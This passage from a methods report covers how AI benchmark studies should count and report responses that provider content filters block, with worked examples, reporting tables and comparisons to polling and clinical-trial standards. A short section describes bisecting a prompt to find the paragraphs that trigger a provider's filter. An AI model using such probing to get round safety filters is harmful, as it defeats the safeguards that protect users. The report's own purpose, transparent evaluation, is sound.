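### Why answered-only scores cannot rank models that answered different items

Counting blocks as failures gives a misleading measure of a model's ability. But Saban and colleagues warn against ranking models by their answered-only scores, because each score covers a different set of tasks.

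Suppose two equally good models take a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each would solve 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. But a filter blocks 40 of the hard questions for model A and none for model B.

| How the evaluator scores the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks count as failures | 42 of 100 (42%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Blocks dropped | 42 of 60 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
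| Only the 60 questions that both answered | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

The models do not differ, but Model A appears worse under the first rule and much better under the second. Only the comparison on shared questions shows no difference.

Something similar probably happened in GlobeBench. Long tasks, which depend on events more than 40 turns back, have an average success rate of 11.4%, compared with 42.3% for short tasks. Filters stopped Opus 5 on 72.6% of the long tasks but only 40.7% of the short ones. Based on the published figures, short tasks make up about a quarter of the test but more than two-fifths of what Opus 5 answered. A model with average success rates on both kinds would score about 19% on the full test and about 25% on the mix of tasks Opus 5 answered. Roughly five points of Opus 5's 44.2% score may therefore come from having easier tasks.

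That adjustment accounts for only one known difference. For Fable 5.1, the filter blocked long and short tasks equally often, but it removed most of the code and left nearly all the games, which had the highest average success rate of the five subject areas. Other, unmeasured differences may remain, such as more frequent blocking of the longest or most technical examples within each group.

Comparing models only on tasks that they all answered is better. Saban and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could do this for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. But ranking all 20 models this way could use at most the 323 tasks that Fable 5 answered, a fifth of the test. Comparing each pair of models on its own shared tasks would keep more of the data, but the resulting ranking could be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

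In the published GlobeBench results, Opus 5.5 ranks below Grok 4.6, having solved 430 tasks to Grok's 459. But Opus 5.5's filter blocked 675 tasks, and solving 30 of those, or 4%, would have put it ahead. Since it solved 45% of the tasks it answered, it is almost certainly the better simulator.

Opus 5.5 would have needed to solve 380 of the blocked tasks, or 56%, to overtake GPT-6 Astra, which solved 809 tasks. That is a higher success rate than Opus 5.5 had on the other tasks. Astra's first place is therefore probably right, but the published data can't rule out that Opus 5.5 would have come first without the blocks.

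## How to report blocked responses

Readers can recalculate results like those from EnigmaForge and GlobeBench only because the researchers published how many requests the filters blocked. Existing guidance rarely asks for such counts. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in a 2026 request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes refusal testing from its scope.

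Two other proposals come closer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under it, reports should state which safeguards were active and how far refusals affected the results, but its summary checklist omits the number of blocked requests. The template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has fields for access constraints and for tests on versions other than the released model. The items below come mostly from studies that already report some of their blocks well.

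### What to save for each request

| Field | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw status and error code | Whether an error was a block or an overloaded server |
| Stop reason | Whether a filter ended a reply that arrived with status 200 |
| Block reason or category | Which filter acted, and whether it fits the topic of the test |
| Partial text | Whether any harmful content got out before the block |
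| Number of attempts, with the result of each | Whether retries hid some blocks |
| Block flag, separate from the grader's label | What the score would be under another counting rule |

Mittal set a separate field, `provider_filter_blocked`, to true for blocked responses labelled `REFUSE`, so anyone with the data can count those responses under a different rule.

A script should set this flag from the API response, because a block may not be visible in the text. Mittal's classifier labels any reply shorter than 30 characters as a refusal. If Azure's output filter returned an empty reply with status 200, the classifier would label it a refusal. Mittal's one published example is a 400 error, so it is unclear whether an output block would also get the flag.

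The number of attempts matters even in a careful study. Zhao and Lin mention that 5,172 calls to the tested models failed and that their software retried them, but they don't break the failures down by cause. On the route they used for OpenAI's models, a cyber block also arrives as a failed call. If a retry succeeded after a block, the run would have continued and the block would be missing from their total of ten. Most of the failures were probably ordinary server errors, but only a log of every attempt could confirm that.

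For an agent, the record should also include the step at which the block occurred and what the agent had already done. Zhao and Lin decided in advance to count a run as harmful if the agent took a prohibited action before being blocked. No run in their test ended this way, but it could easily happen in longer tasks, and an evaluator who counted every block as safe would miss the harm.

### Counts that add up to the requests sent

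For each model, a study should report the number of answers, model-written refusals, blocks, technical failures and unknowns. These five counts should add up to the number of requests sent. Checking this takes little effort and can reveal unnoticed gaps.

Eisner published most of the necessary counts for EnigmaForge. The "coverage" column in the main results gives the number of puzzles answered out of 600, and a second table splits the missing answers into blocks and transport failures for ten models. The last two columns below are calculated from that second table.

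| Model | Blocked | Transport failures | Answered | Total | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 14 | 600 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 443 | 600 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 36 | 563 | 599 | 1 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0 | 34 | 565 | 599 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0 | 0 | 597 | 597 | 3 |

Five missing puzzles out of thousands make no difference to the results. The nine that Claude Opus 5.5 did not answer are a bit more interesting, because Opus 5.5 is not in the second table, so a reader can't tell whether a filter blocked those responses.

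Kimi K3's row is a better argument for publishing raw status codes, which would show whether any of the 157 transport failures Eisner recorded for it were blocks. Eisner recorded no blocks for Kimi K3, but Potash found that its host, Moonshot, returns blocks as HTTP 400 errors, which a script could mistake for transport failures. Potash also found that Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, rejected every prompt with 1,024 paragraphs, using error code 1301 for "potentially unsafe or sensitive content". Some of the transport failures in EnigmaForge could therefore be blocks, but ordinary failures seem more likely because the puzzles are about invented shipping records and similar subjects, and GPT-6 Astra also had 50 transport failures.

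A study that reports results by topic should also report blocked responses by topic, not just a total for each model. Saffari and Pierri broke down their blocks by search category. In their chart of graders' votes, Young and Moody hatched the cells where the provider had rejected some of the prompts, so readers can see from the chart which figures are based on incomplete data.

### What belongs in the results and the methods

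The results should show the all-requests rate and the answered-only rate side by side, followed by the worst-case bounds. They should also show whether any model changes rank when the counting rule changes. Zhao and Lin do nearly all of this by printing every model's safety score both with and without the blocked runs. Jordan puts Opus 5's block rate in a column beside the models' own refusal rates, which takes very little space. Readers can calculate from the two columns that, on OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounts for 73.7% of what would otherwise look like over-refusal by Opus 5.

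The methods section should let someone else send the same requests to the same system.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Access path: provider, any router, interface, account type, region | A reader may blame the model's developer for a filter run by another company |
| Dates of the test | A later test may disagree because the provider changed the filter |
| Filter settings | A stricter setting can look like a more cautious model |
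| Fallback policy | Another model's answers may be in the score |
| Retry policy | Block rates from different studies can't be compared |

Young and Moody named the router and the company behind it, gave the month, and warned that their count of 123 blocks may change as the provider revises its filters. Zhao and Lin listed the model name they sent to each API, the type of interface, and the dates of their runs, 3 to 5 November 2026. They also gave the version of Inspect they used, 0.3.281. Inspect had changed how it handled some blocks a few weeks earlier, and readers can tell from the version number that the newer rules applied.

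### A completed example

BioDisclose is a good study for trying out these items because Zhu and colleagues thought about blocks in advance and published a separate analysis of them. The table gives the items for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Derived" marks figures calculated from published counts.

| Item | GPT-5.6 Sol | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw status | A status label for each request | Saved in logs, not published |
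| Stop reason | – | Not given |
| Block reason | – | Not given |
| Partial text | None expected, since the blocks came before generation | Inferred |
| Attempts per request | – | Not given |
| Separate block flag | Yes | Described in the paper |
| Requests sent | 480 | Published |
| Answers with at least general concepts | 127 | Published |
| Model-written refusals and safe redirections | 260 | Derived |
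| Blocks | 93 (19.4%) | Published |
| Technical failures | – | Not given |
| Unknown | – | Not given |
| Detailed disclosure, all requests | 21.5% | Published |
| Detailed disclosure, answered requests only | 26.6% | Published |
| Worst-case bounds without the filter | 21.5% to 40.8% | Derived |
| 95% interval, with blocks counted as non-disclosures | 13.8% to 29.6% | Published |
| Rank among five models, lowest disclosure first | Second at both published rates, third at the upper bound | Derived |
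| Blocks by topic | – | Not given |
| Access path | OpenAI's official API | Published, without account type or region |
| Exact model identifier and dates | – | Saved in logs, not published |
| Filter settings | The provider's usual safeguards, unchanged | Published |
| Fallback policy | – | Not given |
| Retry policy | – | Not given |

The counts add up to 480 only because the 260 was calculated by subtracting the other figures from the total. Zhu and colleagues sorted every response into an ordinary reply, a model-written refusal or a block, with no category for technical failures. They also capped replies at 2,048 tokens. If Sol used all of those tokens on reasoning and returned nothing, the automated grader would probably have put the empty reply at the lowest level, and it would be among the 260. If there were no such cases, reporting "technical failures: 0" would have made that clear.

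The derived figure can also be used to calculate Sol's refusal rate, which the paper doesn't report. The rate is 73.5% if blocked responses count as refusals, 67.2% if they are excluded, and 54.2% if they count toward the total but not as refusals. All three rates count replies that redirected the user without an outright refusal as refusals.

The missing dates look like an oversight. The main text refers readers to the appendices for exact model identifiers and evaluation dates, but the appendix says only that they are in the logs. Publishing the identifiers and dates would reveal nothing dangerous.

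Most of this table belongs in an appendix. In the main text, two sentences can carry the result:

With the usual safeguards on in OpenAI's API, GPT-5.6 Sol gave detailed disclosures in response to 103 of 480 requests (21.5%). Filters blocked another 93 requests (19.4%), so the rate among the 387 answered requests was 26.6%. Without the filters, Sol's rate across all 480 requests could have been anywhere from 21.5% to 40.8%, so we cannot tell from these data whether it would disclose more or less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.7%).

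The first sentence describes the deployed system, and the second describes the model. Anyone who quotes only the first will still report the block rate.

### How opinion polls count people who don't answer

Pollsters have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard definitions for assigning every sampled person or phone number a final code, such as interview, refusal or non-contact. It also publishes numbered formulas for calculating response rates, and pollsters are supposed to say which one they used.

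Suppose a pollster calls 1,000 numbers and gets 300 complete interviews and 200 refusals. Another 100 numbers belong to households where nobody was available. Nobody answers the other 400, so the pollster doesn't know whether those numbers belong to households.

| AAPOR rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response Rate 1: every unknown number counts as a household | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Response Rate 3: an estimated share of them count, here half | 300 / 800 | 37.5% |
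| Response Rate 5: none of them count | 300 / 600 | 50% |
| Cooperation Rate 1: only people the pollster reached | 300 / 500 | 60% |

All four figures describe the same calls, so a pollster who wrote only "we had a good response" could mean any of them. Similarly, a safety evaluator who reports a refusal rate could have counted blocks in several ways. Numbering the formulas lets pollsters show which one they used, and the separate code for unknown cases stops them from quietly adding those cases to whichever group suits them. Safety evaluators could adopt both practices.

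A missing answer means something different in a poll than in a safety evaluation. When a household doesn't pick up the phone, the pollster learns almost nothing about its opinions, so the non-response is only a gap in the data. A blocked response is also something the user experienced, so it counts as a result when scoring the system. The word "refusal" causes confusion too, because a refusal is missing data in a poll but is often what a safety test is meant to measure.

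Repeated attempts also affect polls and evaluations differently. Calling a household again usually improves a poll, since the person's opinion is the same whenever the pollster gets through. Resending a blocked prompt can produce a different reply, and it replaces the block, which was part of the system's real behaviour, with a later result. Evaluators rarely face AAPOR's hardest problem, estimating how many unanswered phone numbers were eligible, because they chose every prompt and know that it belongs in the test.

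### How clinical trials count people who drop out

McCaslin and colleagues name the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials as an example of reporting rules that helped a field. These guidelines call for a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers assessed, assigned to each treatment, lost during the trial and included in the analysis, with reasons for the losses. A similar diagram for Sol would start with 480 requests, show 93 blocked by the filter, and end with 387 graded replies, of which 103 contained detailed disclosures.

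Trials also use intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers compare everyone in the groups they were originally assigned to, including people who stopped taking the drug. If researchers dropped those people, the groups might no longer be comparable. For example, if a drug made its sickest patients feel worse and they quit, the remaining patients would look healthier than the comparison group even if the drug did nothing for them.

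Evaluators don't assign prompts to models at random, as clinical trials assign patients to treatments, but they usually send every model the same set, which also makes the comparison fair from the start. Answered-only rates lose this fairness because each model's rate covers only the prompts its filter let through. Counting every request in the score of the model it was sent to is the closest match to intention-to-treat analysis.

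The intention-to-treat rule needs little adjustment for a system score, because the evaluator knows what the user received. It is harder to apply to a model score, because there is no reply to examine if the model never wrote one. Patients who stop taking a drug can often still come in for a final examination, so researchers know how their illness developed. Blocked requests are more like patients who can no longer be reached, whose results intention-to-treat cannot supply. Trial researchers have to make assumptions about those patients and test how much the assumptions matter, which is also the purpose of worst-case bounds.

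Trial researchers often like intention-to-treat analysis because including people who quit tends to make an effective drug look less effective, so the analysis is usually cautious about claims of benefit. Counting every block as a refusal has no such tendency. On harmful prompts, it makes the model with the most blocks look safer, so describing it as "conservative, like intention-to-treat" would often be wrong.

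### What system cards and institute reports disclose

Official documents from 2026 can be clear about whether filters were on but much less clear about what the filters stopped. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is the best example of both in this report. Anthropic said that the safeguards were off for Mythos 5.1's Firefox result and that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests.

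This disclosure is useful, and many benchmark papers disclose less. But "consistently" could mean 80% of requests or all of them. A count for each test would show whether any of the cyber results came from Fable 5.1 or all of them came from the fallback model.

The public accounts of the UK AI Security Institute's July and September tests report that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, which was the setting that mattered most. Comparing the models also requires the number of runs for each, which the public figures for the July test don't include.

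A provider may still run filters for biology or other topics after switching off its cyber classifiers. Reports of tests run with those classifiers off should therefore include a block count, even if it is zero. A count of zero would confirm that the provider had changed the setting correctly and that every run ended for a reason other than a block.

McCaslin and colleagues warn about the opposite problem, in which a company publishes only results with its safeguards on, so the model looks less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak. This gives companies more reason than most outside evaluators to report both settings, because outsiders usually can't turn the filters off. But anyone can count the blocked responses. The preprints by Eisner and by Zhao and Lin, none of whom works for the companies they tested, give more usable counts than the other documents compared here.

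### Objections to reporting this much

#### Providers don't say why they blocked a request

A reporting standard cannot make providers explain why they blocked a request. For example, the largest of Potash's requests to Moonshot and Z.ai contained about 126,000 tokens, and the error message did not identify which passage caused the whole prompt to be rejected.

If the provider gives no reason for a block, an evaluator can record that. The evaluator can still calculate the block count, both rates and the bounds, since none of them depend on the reason, but readers won't be able to tell a sensible block from a false alarm.

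Sometimes the evaluator can find the cause anyway. Potash split a rejected set of 1,024 paragraphs into ever smaller groups until he found the ones that triggered Moonshot's filter. This took 105 requests and cost little, because Moonshot doesn't charge for rejected requests and Potash cut the successful ones off after a few tokens. The filter was inconsistent, so he counted a group as blocked after one rejection but as passing only after three passes in a row. Otherwise, one mistaken pass could have sent the search to the wrong half. This much work makes sense for a handful of important blocks, but probably not for hundreds.

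#### Detailed logs could help people get past the filters

A list showing which harmful prompts were not blocked would help an attacker, especially if it includes the model's answers.

This objection justifies care with individual prompts, but it is a weak argument against publishing totals. Anyone with an account can learn what a filter blocks by sending prompts and watching for errors. Potash needed 105 requests to find the triggers in one large document. Reporting that a filter blocked 19.4% of a test gives an attacker no comparable information.

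Zhu and colleagues plan to handle the risk with a release policy that lets them share each response's status and disclosure level while withholding the most dangerous prompts and answers, or giving vetted researchers access to them. This protects a benchmark whose full prompts are private. It would do much less for HarmBench, because anyone can download its prompts and use the prompt numbers to match block flags to the text. For public collections of harmful prompts, it is safer to publish counts by topic and share prompt-level flags only with people who need to check the work.

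McCaslin and colleagues suggest that if even the counts seem sensitive, evaluators give the details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, which then adds a statement to the published report. *Evaluation Cards* recommends that evaluators who leave something out explain how they weighed openness against the risk of misuse. A reader then knows that a figure exists and who has seen it, which is better than omitting the figure without comment but not as useful as publishing it.

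#### Extra rates are a burden on readers

Evaluators should choose one main rate that fits the question and put the others in an appendix unless they change a conclusion. A results table with four versions of every score would be hard to read, and people might pick the version they liked.

The way blocks are counted can change a refusal rate by at most the block rate, so evaluators can use the block rate to decide how much detail to report. For example, two models might refuse 30% and 40% of prompts when blocks are counted in the total but not as refusals. If their block rates are 2% and 1%, their possible refusal rates are 30–32% and 40–41%. These ranges don't overlap, so the order stays the same however blocks are treated, and one sentence saying so would be enough. If the block rates were 15% and 1%, the ranges would be 30–45% and 40–41%, and readers would need the full bounds because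 the ranges overlap.

The extra work for evaluators depends mostly on when they start saving the complete API response. Saving it from the first request takes a few lines of code. If the script saved only the reply text, the evaluator may have to run the whole test again, by which time the filter may have changed. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often test models on tight commercial schedules. That leaves little time to reconstruct thousands of error messages before a release.

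### A minimum version for small studies

A student testing two models on 200 prompts can report less than the full list, but should include at least the number of requests sent to each model, the number blocked, and the rule for counting a response as blocked. One more sentence can cover the access path, dates, filter settings, and retry and fallback policies. The student should also keep the raw responses, even if they don't publish them.

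Sharshar and colleagues come close to this in a short appendix on harmful humour. They distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by the provider, explain how they counted the blocks, and list the blocked or empty responses for each closed model and type of content. They could have listed blocks and empty responses separately, since an empty response may have another cause.

Some small studies should report more than the minimum. The worst-case bounds belong in the main text if they could change the order of two models or the study's conclusion. If a study reports separate results for a topic that filters often target, such as biology or sexual content, it should also report how many responses were blocked for that topic. Blocks can cluster in one part of a study even when the overall block rate is low, as they did in Young and Moody's AdvBench prompts.

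For most small studies, though, a note of this length would do:

> Filters blocked 6 of 200 requests to model A and none of 200 to model B, and we counted these blocks as refusals. We sent each request once to the provider's own API between 3 and 5 March, with default filters, no retries and no fallback model.
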